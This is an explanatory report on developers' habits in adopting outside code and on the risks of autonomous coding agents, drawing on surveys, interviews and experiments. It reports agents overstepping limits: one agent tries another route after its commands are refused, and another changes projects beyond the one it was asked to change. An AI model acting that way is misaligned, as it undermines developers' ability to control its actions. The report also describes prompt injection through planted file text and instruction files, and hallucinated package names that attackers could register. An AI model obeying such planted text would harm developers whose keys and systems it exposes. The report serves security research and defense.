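# How developers' habits in adopting code shape the risks of autonomous coding agents

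## How outside code reaches a developer's machine, and what coding agents change

Software developers write only part of the code in their programs. The rest is outside code written by strangers, such as a few lines from a forum answer or a package that thousands of other projects use. Developers also install outside code as extensions for their editors. Researchers have long studied how developers choose this code and whether they look at it before running it. An *adoption habit* is a developer's regular way of finding, choosing, checking or keeping outside code.

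Some of this work has now passed to *coding agents*, programs built on a language model that edit files, run commands and install software to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. A developer asks for a change in plain English and the agent makes it, fetching outside code if the task seems to need it. With agents, developers also have new things to adopt, such as folders of instructions written by strangers, and they must repeatedly decide whether to let the agent act.

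Coding agents are already in common use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells programming tools, reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that developers estimated agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and about 22% of them put the share above 80%. These estimates are rough, since developers answered from memory in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April poll of 1,100 developers and other working professionals, found that 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% in 2025. The gap between the two surveys is probably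 partly because JetBrains counted only people who program in their jobs.

### Routes and decisions

Outside code reaches a developer's machine in four main ways. A copied snippet is a few lines pasted into a program. A pasted install command is a line copied from a web page into the terminal, and it often downloads a script and immediately runs it. A package is a bundle of reusable code. A package that a project needs and downloads from a registry, such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), is a *dependency* of that project, and it usually has dependencies of its own. An editor extension adds features to the program the developer writes code in.

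| Route | Who wrote it | Who checks it on the way | When it first runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied snippet | A forum user, a blogger or a language model | The developer, perhaps helped by other readers' votes and comments | When the developer runs the program that now contains it |
| Pasted install command | Whoever controls the script behind the web address | The developer, who usually sees the address and not the script | At once |
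| Package | Its maintainers, and those of every package beneath it | The registry, minimally | During installation, if it has an install script and the package manager allows it; otherwise when the program loads it |
| Editor extension | A company or a volunteer | The marketplace, moderately | When the editor loads it, then in every later session |

An *install script* is code that a package runs on the developer's machine during installation, before the developer has used any of the package's features. The words "minimally" and "moderately" come from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several kinds of add-on and rates the vetting of npm packages and editor plugins. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not measure how many bad packages each registry catches.

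Whatever the route, the developer must decide how to find the code, which candidate to choose, how thoroughly to check it, and how to keep it up to date. How developers find code has changed most visibly. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI agent.

OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025), from an industry foundation for open-source security, is a semi-official standard for choosing and checking packages. It lists 36 checks. Several concern the choice of package, including whether the project needs it at all, whether its name is the real one or a near-copy that an attacker registered in the hope of a typing error, whether it has had a release in the past 12 months, and whether it has more than one maintainer. The guide also recommends checking how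 widely others use the software. A *popularity signal* is a public count of this kind, such as stars or downloads, that a developer can read in a second.

Checking takes longer. The guide asks developers to read the install scripts, look for code that sends out login keys or environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), and try the package in isolation first. Probably no one does all 36 checks for a small helper package. Developers rely on a shorter set of their own checks, which make up their adoption habits.

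Developers have to keep outside code up to date for as long as they use it. They can *pin* a dependency or extension, locking it to one exact version. Pinning blocks malicious new releases, but it also blocks security fixes. A copied snippet has no version, so it stays as it was pasted unless someone remembers where it came from and updates it.

### How an agent works

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and describe each one as a language model plus a harness. The model by itself can only produce text, and the harness is the conventional program around it that turns some of this text into actions.

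The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness gives the model the developer's request and any relevant files (read). The model chooses a next step (plan) and writes it as a tool call, such as a command to run, which the harness carries out (act). The harness then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model (observe). The loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, implements this loop in roughly 100 lines of Python, with the command line as its only tool.

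Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent asked to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. If the error is a missing package, the natural next step is to install it, which gives the developer a new dependency that they didn't look for. The model supplies the package name from memory or from the error message, and it may be a *hallucinated package*, a name that the model invented and that an attacker could register.

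The agent has the developer's own access because the developer started it, and an operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent with far fewer rights would be much less useful, because it has to run the same build tools and tests as the developer. But the account that can run the tests can usually also read the developer's keys and upload them.

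For a developer who uses an agent, outside text is a hazard as well as outside code. The model receives the developer's request, file contents and command output in one conversation, so a sentence that a stranger planted in a file can work as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*.

### What there is to adopt now

An *agent extension* is anything a developer adds to an agent to expand what it can do. The most widely supported kind is the *skill*, a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent reads and follows. Liu and colleagues give the example of a code review skill. Its text file contains a name, a description, some trigger phrases and three steps in plain English, one of which tells the agent to run a bundled Python script on every source file. Claude Code loads the description into the model's context when a session starts and loads the rest when a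 task calls for it. So a skill may run weeks after a developer installs it, in the middle of another task.

An *MCP server* is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. For example, a server might let the agent query a database or post to an issue tracker. A *plugin* is a package of additions to an agent and may contain skills. Of the eleven agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study, nine support skills and eight support MCP. Skills and MCP servers can both execute any code, and Liu and colleagues rate the vetting of both as minimal, the same as for npm packages.

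Developers can more easily overlook an *instruction file*, a text file in a project that an agent reads as guidance, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Most are harmless notes on how to run the tests. But anyone who downloads a stranger's project also gets its instruction file, and the agent may well read it when the developer has not.

### Letting the agent act

The agent can do nearly anything the developer can, so its makers place controls between the model's proposal and the action. One is the *permission prompt*, which lets the developer approve or refuse a single action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

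Permission prompts pile up quickly, and developers can reduce them in several ways. One is to answer "Yes, don't ask again", an option that appears in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. This saves an *allow rule*, a setting that approves a class of actions in advance, such as every run of a project's tests. According to Anthropic, a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the prompt named. But teams can also share permission settings along with a project's code, so a developer may be working under allow rules that a colleague wrote.

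In *bypass mode*, the most permissive mode, the agent asks for permission only before a handful of especially destructive actions. Anthropic tells developers to use it only in isolated environments. Claude Code shows a warning the first time a developer uses it, and normally doesn't show the warning again once the developer accepts it.

*Auto mode* is a Claude Code setting in which a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions in the developer's place. File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip this review. By default, the classifier blocks commands that download code and immediately run it, but lets the agent install dependencies already declared in the project's files. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Auto mode is now the default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, so developers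 who never open the settings will see few prompts, although Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

Permissions determine whether an action runs, while a *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but developers or their employers have to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, it covers only shell commands, so MCP servers and the agent's file-editing tools run outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex starts inside a sandbox by default, with the network off and write access limited to the project folder and temporary directories. Codex prompts the developer when a command needs more access, though it has its own bypass flag. It also always prompts the developer before using an MCP tool labeled "destructive", but this check relies on the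 tool's provider to label the tool honestly.

### The risk surface, with an example

The *risk surface* is all the points at which outside code or text can cause harm, given the access it receives. Its size depends on what the developer adopts, what access it gets, and how closely anyone checks it. These factors compound, so code that no one has read can do little in a sealed sandbox with nothing valuable inside but can empty a cloud account if it runs with access to the developer's keys.

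A developer who wants to shrink every picture in a folder to a thumbnail could copy a 15-line snippet from a forum. If the snippet calls only code that is already on the machine, those 15 lines are all the developer adopts. They run with the developer's access, but only when the developer runs the program. Reading them takes a minute, though the developer may not do it.

The developer could instead install an image-processing package. The adopted code would then include the package and all its dependencies, perhaps thousands of lines written by people whose names the developer will never see. This code has the same access as the snippet, possibly from the moment of installation, and it goes wherever the finished program goes, including the company's servers. Hardly anyone will read it all, so the only checks left are the package's name, a sign of its popularity, and whatever the registry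 has done to screen it.

With an agent, the developer could install a thumbnail skill instead and ask for thumbnails. The agent matches the request to the skill's description, reads the instructions, installs the image package they name and runs the script in the folder. The developer has adopted the instructions, the script and the package with all its dependencies, so using the skill involves both of the other routes. The skill has the same access as the agent, which is the project folder without the network in Codex's default sandbox, and the developer's whole account in Claude Code without a sandbox.

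Skills fare worst on checking. Liu and colleagues use the term *consent gap* for the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does, and they write that an approved skill can read files, download code and open connections without further prompts. That seems too strong for Claude Code in Manual mode, which still prompts the user before running the command that starts a skill's script. But the prompt shows a command, and approving it covers everything the script then does. The classifier in auto mode probably can't judge the script any better. Claude Code sends it actions to review without the contents of files the agent has read, so that hostile text in those files cannot directly influence its decision. A separate scan looks for suspicious text before the model reads it.

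### What the evidence can show

What we can learn about these habits depends on how they are studied. Interviews and surveys record what people say. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, but this doesn't show how often they verify it. Survey trends are even less reliable because the questions change. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* has to define "professional" differently for 2026 because the survey stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. Experiments show what people do when observed. A researcher can change one thing and measure the effect, but participants know they are in a study and seldom risk their own passwords. Usage logs, repository records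 and marketplace counts show what people do unobserved, including how often they approve an agent's actions, but usually not why. These records can also miss agents' work. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, which counts agents' public output, cautions that work done in editors often appears under the developer's own identity. Incidents show the harm people suffer. A single incident proves that an attack can work, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the times a developer installed something unread and nothing happened.

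## Interviews and surveys on what developers say they check

### How developers say they choose packages

Developers say they look at how many other people use a package and whether anyone is still working on it. For *Always Contribute Back*, Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, architects and engineers in 2022, each from a different company, and asked how they select open source components. Sixteen named some measure of popularity, such as downloads or GitHub stars. Eleven wanted a large and active community, ten looked at recent activity, and ten looked for particular features. Five would avoid a visibly inactive project, and four would avoid one with few contributors. A developer can find most of this information on a project's web page in under a minute.

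*A Qualitative Study on Developers’ Security Library Decisions*, a 2018 conference poster by Groeber, Schrader and colleagues, reports much the same answers from 20 professional developers. (Most of these studies use the word *library*, which here can be read as *package*.) All 20 had recently chosen a library that affected security or privacy, so one might expect them to be more cautious. Fourteen looked for a large user base, 14 looked for active maintenance, and 18 talked about how easy the library was to use.

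Developers in the same interviews described short searches. All 20 started on the web, and only eight mentioned asking colleagues later. They typically picked an early result, tried it, and became more committed to it as they learned how it worked. Fourteen said they had considered no alternatives, so most were only checking whether one candidate was good enough. Popularity probably counts twice, because popular libraries also tend to come up first in a search.

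Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, identified 26 factors in choosing a library from interviews with 16 practitioners, then asked 115 others how much each factor influenced them. Nine of the factors are below. The rows don't add up to 100% because some respondents said a factor did not apply.

| Factor | High influence | Low or moderate influence | No influence |
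|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | 37% | 0% |
| Ease of use | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Documentation | 51% | 47% | 1% |
| License | 45% | 42% | 11% |
| Active maintenance | 44% | 47% | 7% |
| Security | 39% | 53% | 4% |
| Fit for purpose | 36% | 52% | 7% |
| Popularity | 30% | 59% | 10% |
| Well tested | 11% | 68% | 18% |

Popularity ranks surprisingly low, given that most of the 16 interviewees had brought it up. This is probably because developers use popularity to estimate other qualities. One interviewee counted how many other projects depended on a library and reasoned, "If lots of libraries use this one, it is a stable one." This developer wants stability, the top factor in the table, and the count is an easy way to estimate it.

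The ratings may understate factors that developers take for granted, though. Only 36% gave fit for purpose a high rating, but presumably nobody adopts a library that doesn't do the job. Respondents may have focused on what separates one working candidate from another. A list of factors also doesn't explain how developers use them to reach a decision. Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024), in *How do people decide?*, interviewed 24 professionals to build a model of that process, and noted that researchers still knew relatively little about it despite all the research on factors.

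### Where security comes in, and whose job it is

Nearly all developers say they consider security when adopting code, but few rank it among their top concerns. In a survey by Larios Vargas and colleagues, only 4% of respondents said security had no influence, but more than half rated its influence as low or moderate. Wermke and colleagues interviewed 25 people, eight of whom said they looked for a good security history, half as many as named popularity. Three said they would exclude a component because of vulnerable or malicious code.

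Some developers also leave the security check until later. One of Larios Vargas and colleagues' interviewees called it important, "but I do not check it up-front", and would probably run an analysis tool later. Waiting is sensible if the danger is an honest mistake in the library, which does no harm until the finished program is in use, but a malicious install script will already have run before the check.

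When these interviewees talk about security, they mostly mean honest mistakes. They mention vulnerability scores, vulnerability databases and how often a library has had problems before. A package that an attacker published yesterday has a clean record on all of these. Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, asked 75 people who write or maintain npm packages to rank eight threats. Supply chain attacks came first, just ahead of vulnerabilities in dependencies. Near-copies of package names, the older threat most similar to hallucinated packages, tied for last.

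Most of the developers in the 2018 interviews did not see security as part of their role, including some who were the only developer on a project or whose software handled customers' data. They relied instead on the open source community, which 18 of the 20 said they trusted. One explained, "I only fleetingly looked at the source code, but it's used widely". Only four mentioned looking for audits, code reviews or certifications.

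This arrangement has a weakness, because every developer can rely on others to check the code. None of the 20 interviewees mentioned having reviewed open source code. One expected developers with more security expertise to do it, and said the work was too complex and took too much time. Groeber and colleagues acknowledge that other contributions may not have come up in the interviews, but they suspect that developers rely on a community in which few people check the code.

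Peruma and colleagues' survey of 75 people who publish npm packages gives a rough idea of how publishers handle security. About 77% called security important or extremely important in their work, but only 32% rated their own packages very secure. Sixty protected their npm account with two-factor authentication and 49 used automated vulnerability scanning, but only 29 did a security-focused code review before publishing. When asked how often they updated their own dependencies or audited them for vulnerabilities, 14 answered "never". Outsiders may also review the most popular packages, but a developer who assumes that someone has read a typical npm package for security problems is probably wrong more often than right.

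Fifty-one of the 75 developers had dropped a dependency over security concerns. Of these, 41 cited its maintainers having abandoned or deprecated it, 29 cited unpatched vulnerabilities, and 28 cited a maintainer who did not respond to security issues. So even when developers act on security, they often rely on signs of maintenance, the same signs they used to choose the package.

An employer could take over some of the checking. Sixteen of Wermke and colleagues' 25 interviewees had a company or team policy on outside code, but the policies varied widely. At one company somebody had to vet and approve every library. Another company's policy was to avoid old and unsupported components, but it left individual developers to make sure they did. Some policies were mainly about licenses. About half of the interviewees said that nobody with a security background worked on their projects, and only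 six would bring in a security team if a component turned out to be compromised.

Lack of time is a weak explanation for how developers choose packages. Only seven of the 20 developers in the 2018 interviews said that time pressure made them choose faster than they would like, and 11 said it played no role, especially in security-critical cases. Yet 49 of the 75 developers in Peruma and colleagues' survey named time as an obstacle to securing their packages. The two results are consistent if developers choose packages quickly because they assume that others have already done the slow work of checking them.

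Better tools have not clearly changed this. Seventeen of Wermke and colleagues' interviewees had never heard of tools that automatically rate a project. Only four knew of OpenSSF's Scorecard, which scores a project's security practices, and none of them had used it. Thirty-five of the npm developers complained that security scanners raise too many false alarms.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

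A developer who supervises a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or opening a file. The code stays in the project, where the developer can read it at any time. But an agent that reads a password file and sends it somewhere may leave no trace in the code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half of them used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. Respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. But 64% often approved at least one of the seven types without close review.

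About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. This group was only slightly more careful with the agents' actions, as 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents.

Wu and colleagues express the gap as an odds ratio. Among the careful code reviewers, 64 often approved without close review and 41 did not, so the odds were 64 divided by 41, or 1.56. Among the others, the numbers were 65 and 32, which gives odds of 2.03. The ratio of the two is 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42. Careful reviewers might therefore have less than half the odds of the others, or odds about 40% higher. The survey is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated, but it does show that developers can review code carefully and still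 often approve without close review, as 64 of the 105 careful reviewers did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line listings of changes, less often approved actions without checking them for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. The link may also arise because meticulous people both inspect diffs and read prompts.

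How much autonomy an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the work. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings and differences between activities for about 2%, while the statistical model left the remaining 70% unexplained. This is roughly what one would expect if developers form a habit and apply it to all their work. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they reported no more safeguards than other developers.

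When developers step in, they are usually correcting the agent's work. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Just 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

### Knowing about incidents

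Around two-thirds of Wu and colleagues' respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and excessive permissions, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or questionable practice involving agents. Seventy percent of those who knew of one (103 of 147) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who reported knowing of none.

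Informed developers were about 1.6 times as likely to skip a close review (70% versus 43%). The odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities, is about 3, with a confidence interval from 1.46 to 6.38. The interval is wide because the comparison group has only 46 people, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Wu and colleagues don't claim that reading about incidents makes developers careless, and their survey can't show that it does. They asked everyone only once, so they cannot tell whether the knowledge or the habit came first. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76, when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited. But they had no measure of workload or the kind of task, either of which could affect the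 result. Some people also tick more boxes than others on any questionnaire, although the result held when the researchers excluded 12 respondents who had given the same answer for all seven types of action.

The question about awareness was also very broad. Knowing that agents sometimes write passwords directly into code, for example, counted as awareness. A developer who knows this has good reason to read the agent's code but no particular reason to read its permission prompts.

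Another possibility is that experienced developers monitor the agent as it works instead of approving each action beforehand. In the survey, 57% said they followed the agent's output and intervened when needed, and in Anthropic's usage logs, experienced users both auto-approved more actions and interrupted more often. This may work well enough when an agent is drifting off course, but a developer who sees in the output that the agent has uploaded a key is too late to prevent the leak.

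Awareness does not appear to have led to closer review in this group. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Concern about the risks had no detectable link with the use of safeguards, though worried developers were somewhat more likely to take precautions such as removing sensitive details from their requests.

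### How developers read permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the prompts. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey to see whether others recognized the same behavior. The survey had 115 respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% of the 107 respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Many looked at only part of the request, with 32% checking which file it named and 25% concentrating on the command or the title. Reading the file name is a reasonable shortcut for an edit to one file, but it is less useful when the request is to run a script, because the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

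Familiarity was the main reason people became less vigilant. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. The interviewee was describing *habituation*, the decline in attention to a warning that people see repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher than a third, since people may not notice their own attention slipping.

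The number of prompts also matters. One interviewee said there was no way to get through them all, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. A deadline makes careful review even less likely. One developer described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's code, and shipping it once it worked in testing.

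Some developers relax because they have put the agent in a sandbox. This is the best reason on the list, because a sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone reads the prompt. But it only helps if it covers what the agent is doing, and it doesn't always.

Developers say they pay more attention when a request looks dangerous or out of place. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

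### What they say they would never allow

Salerno and colleagues also asked what developers would refuse. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% to email or other personal information, and 56% to root, meaning full control of the machine. Only 23% would never let it delete files, although 69% were less willing to allow deletion than other requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing than usual to grant read-only requests.

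The first and last of these answers are in tension. Reading a password is enough to expose it, so for secrets, read-only requests are the dangerous kind. Developers may also never get the chance to refuse, because even Claude Code's Manual mode does not generally ask before reading a file in the project, and many projects contain a file of keys. A developer who sincerely intends never to share sensitive data with an agent can therefore share some within the first minute.

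Refusing a request may not enforce the developer's limits either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and took another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Agents try another approach when one is blocked, and often this is what the developer wants. But a developer who refuses one command may be rejecting the whole idea, and a prompt with only "approve" and "refuse" can't record the difference.

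Other interviewees had granted an agent broad access and then found that it did more with that access than they expected. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions technically allowed.

### Choosing skills, tool servers and editor extensions

There is much less interview and survey evidence on how developers choose agent extensions. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Salerno and colleagues report how people find or compare skills, MCP servers or editor extensions. The closest study is *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, for which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies. It covers how companies deploy MCP, and 16 of the 20 interviewees helped run or build MCP servers, so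 their situation differs from that of a developer who finds a stranger's server on a list and installs it.

Here too, the interviews show that concern about security risks is more common than protection against them. About four in five of the practitioners at internet companies named prompt injection and tools that exceed their permissions as the main security risks. The financial companies avoided connections to outside services altogether, and their staff reported almost no risk from outside. Only 30% of teams could set fine-grained permissions for individual interfaces, and most only distinguished administrators from ordinary users. Only 20% of interviewees reported an active defense such as software that detects prompt injection.

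Seventy percent of Chen and colleagues' interviewees wanted a central registry of MCP tools, mainly to stop teams from building the same thing twice. Like npm, such a registry would be convenient, and it would give developers download counts to go by. Developers would probably use these counts as they do for packages, but the interviews can't confirm it.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of agent users, the type of action respondents most often approved without close review was using the internet, outside services or connected tools. If developers look least closely when an agent calls a connected tool, safety depends more on their earlier decision to install it. Researchers have asked developers little about that decision.

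### What resembles the older habits

The clearest similarity is that developers rely on reputation. They trust a package because many others use it, and 57% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. With packages, the reputation at least belongs to what the developer is adopting, whereas Anthropic's reputation is no evidence about a package that Claude Code finds on npm or a web page that it reads.

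Familiarity is also a less reliable guide with agents. Groeber and colleagues' interviewees often went back to a library that they or their company already used, which is fairly sound because the code is mostly unchanged. With an agent, two permission prompts can look almost identical even though the commands they would allow do quite different things. The agent may also have just written the command, so there are no earlier users and no record to consult.

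Developers check what is easy to see, both when choosing packages and when using agents. For packages, they look at documentation, release dates and stars. Among agent users, 74% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67% looked at its reasoning or logs, though 42% admitted they sometimes skimped on checking the reasoning because of time, fatigue or volume. Reviewing changes is a much better check than counting stars because it involves reading the code, but it happens after the agent has acted.

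The two groups differ most in how they see responsibility. The developers in the 2018 interviews mostly thought that security was someone else's job. Agent users do rely on sandboxes and their employers' safeguards, but 46% of Wu and colleagues' respondents feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own. Half said they sometimes approved such code anyway because rewriting it would take too long. This is a different problem from believing that the community has done the job. These developers know the job is theirs but feel unable to keep up with it, so reminding them of their duty would probably achieve little.

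Time pressure differs in a similar way. It played little part in the choice of security libraries, which developers make occasionally, but it comes up often in accounts of permission prompts, which arrive every few seconds. Some of the carelessness with agents may therefore have little to do with old habits and come instead from making the same small decision hundreds of times. None of these researchers asked the same developers about both packages and agents, so it is still a guess that those who pick packages by their stars also approve prompts by default.

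### How far to trust these answers

How careful people say they are depends heavily on how they are asked. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. Similarly, 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, while almost half of the 18 interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described their understanding as partial or nonexistent.

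Most of the error probably makes developers look more careful than they are, since few people like to admit to a researcher that they click "approve" without looking. But Wu and colleagues' 64% could overstate the problem. It includes anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without close review, which is reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. The researchers count this as a habit, not a mistake. The survey had no question about allow rules, however, so a developer who had approved everything in advance, and therefore saw few prompts, could have seemed careful. This gap will grow as more people use modes such as auto mode, in which the developer rarely sees a prompt.

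The samples are small and far from random. Wermke and colleagues found 19 of their 25 interviewees through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and warn against reading their counts as shares of all developers. Peruma and colleagues invited 1,000 npm developers and got 75 usable responses, perhaps from those who cared most about security. More than half of Salerno and colleagues' survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

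Some respondents to online surveys may now be machines. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They threw out 251 because they were completed implausibly fast, and removed others for failed attention checks, duplicate answers or, in five cases, because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be". Reassuringly, the main results pointed the same way among respondents from Prolific, a paid survey platform where nobody had answered too fast. But with this much screening, the researchers may well have excluded some real developers and kept some fake ones.

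Even when developers answer honestly, their answers may not match what they do. In *Towards Understanding and Securing the OSS Supply Chain*, Vu (2022) describes interviews with 25 developers in nine countries about how they choose, manage and update dependencies. Vu says quantitative work is needed to find out whether their behavior matches their answers. Later in the thesis, Vu compares 12 measures of quality and popularity with the number of projects that had adopted each Python package.

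## Laboratory studies of copied code and AI suggestions

Researchers have studied how developers use outside code by giving programmers a task, watching them work and inspecting the code they handed in. Some experiments covered code from forums, and others covered suggestions from AI assistants. With either kind of help, programmers often produce more working programs, and most stop checking once the program works.

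### Copying from a forum

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 54 Android programmers, which they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking For*. One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, and a third only two programming books. The fourth group could use any of these and the rest of the web. Most participants were students, and eight worked as Android programmers.

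Each participant had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks on a half-built app. They had to set up an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate didn't match its name, share one of the app's functions only with the same developer's other apps, store a password, and make a button dial a phone number. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked equally well. For example, the button could open the phone's dialer, or it could place the call itself, which requires a permission the app could do without. The researchers did not mention security in the instructions.

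| Allowed source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |

The forum users got 67% of their tasks working, compared with 40% for the documentation group, but their working code was much less likely to be secure. Both differences are statistically significant. The two groups produced the same number of secure working solutions, and the forum users also produced 17 insecure ones. The documentation group mostly failed the tasks that the forum users solved insecurely. A failed task does no harm in a laboratory, but a developer at work would probably keep searching and might well end up on the forum.

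Everyone in the free-choice group opened at least one page of the official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. They often read the documentation for a while and then pasted a snippet from the forum as time ran out. Their results were closer to those of the forum group. Participants assigned books did well on both counts, but only one person in the free-choice group used one.

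Some participants knew they were doing something unsafe. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. But in 79% of tasks, participants never mentioned security while thinking aloud. Professionals finished more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were no more secure.

### The first experiments with AI assistants

Experiments from 2022 and 2023 are more useful as evidence of how people treat AI suggestions than as a guide to the bug rates of current tools, because the models they used are now obsolete.

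For *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which small memory mistakes often become security holes. Half the students, chosen at random, received suggestions from Codex, an early OpenAI code model that shares its name with today's coding agent.

The researchers tested whether the assistant made security much worse, which they defined as an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line of code. Among functions that compiled, they could rule out an increase that large (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line. Counting per line favors the assisted group a little, because its programs were longer. Per compiling function, assisted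 students averaged 2.21 severe bugs and the others 2.09, still a small difference.

The assisted students wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work. But the students often left bugs in suggestions unfixed. One student received the same memory bug in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them, and handed in a program with four copies of the bug.

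Sandoval and colleagues also had Codex models write the whole program without human help, retrying each function up to ten times until it compiled. This setup was a crude forerunner of a coding agent. They checked five of these programs for security and found 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, about the same rate as in the students' code.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, two hours to complete short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and analyzed five of the tasks. Thirty-three participants could use a stronger version of Codex, and the other 14 had no AI assistant. Everyone could search the web.

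The assisted group gave secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. When asked to encrypt and decrypt text, 21% of assisted participants gave a secure answer, compared with 43% of the others. For a function that should open files in one folder only, the figures were 12% and 29%. When asked to add a record to a database, 36% of assisted participants and 7% of the others wrote code open to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data.

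Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code", which slightly overstates the evidence. When they combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person's result can shift that group's percentages by about seven points.

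In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare, Asokan and Nagappan had 25 people, nearly all students, each write two C programs, one with GitHub Copilot's suggestions and one without. They told participants to write secure code and scored each program by the share of possible flaws it avoided. On the easier problem, writing a sign-in function, the median score was 82 out of 100 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

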